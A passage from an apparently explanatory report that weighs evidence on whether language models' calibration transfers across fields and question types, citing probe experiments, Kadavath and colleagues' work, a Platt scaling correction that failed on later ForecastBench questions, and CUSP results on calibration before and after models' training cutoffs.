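Sarfati and colleagues also trained separate probes on about 4,000 mathematics problems from one collection and tested them on problems from two American mathematics competitions. Because these probes were trained on mathematics, the experiment does not show whether a probe trained on forecasts works in another field.

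### Is calibration a general skill?

If calibration is partly a general skill, a good record in one field is evidence about others. To test this, a researcher could choose a model, a prompt and any correction in advance, then measure calibration on clean questions from several new fields. The fields should differ in difficulty, because a model that is equally confident everywhere could have confidence that matches its accuracy in one field by luck. Comparing five fields would take about 425 independent questions in a single confidence group, or 1,200 with the clustering assumed earlier.

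No study described here has fully done this, but several have tested parts of it. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. The models could partly do this on new kinds of tasks, but their probabilities there were poorly calibrated. The correction described earlier for models trained on human feedback worked on several tests, so some miscalibration may come from a general tendency toward extreme probabilities.

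Such corrections can also fail within a single benchmark. In the study of consistency, correcting the forecasts with Platt scaling made them less accurate on ForecastBench questions from a few months later.

CUSP provides some evidence that a model's calibration on older events can predict its calibration on newer ones when the questions are of the same type. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-5.4's ECE was 0.040 before its cutoff and 0.041 after it. Claude was also well calibrated in both periods, while DeepSeek-R1 was poorly calibrated in both. However, only 123 of the events came after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

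The evidence against transfer between question types also has weaknesses. CUSP's evidence depends on yes-or-no questions with doubtful answers, and the test of conditional forecasts used models that are now at least a year old. Better questions and newer models might show more transfer. Until someone tests this, a user who relies on a record from one type of question to judge another is making an assumption that current studies do not support.
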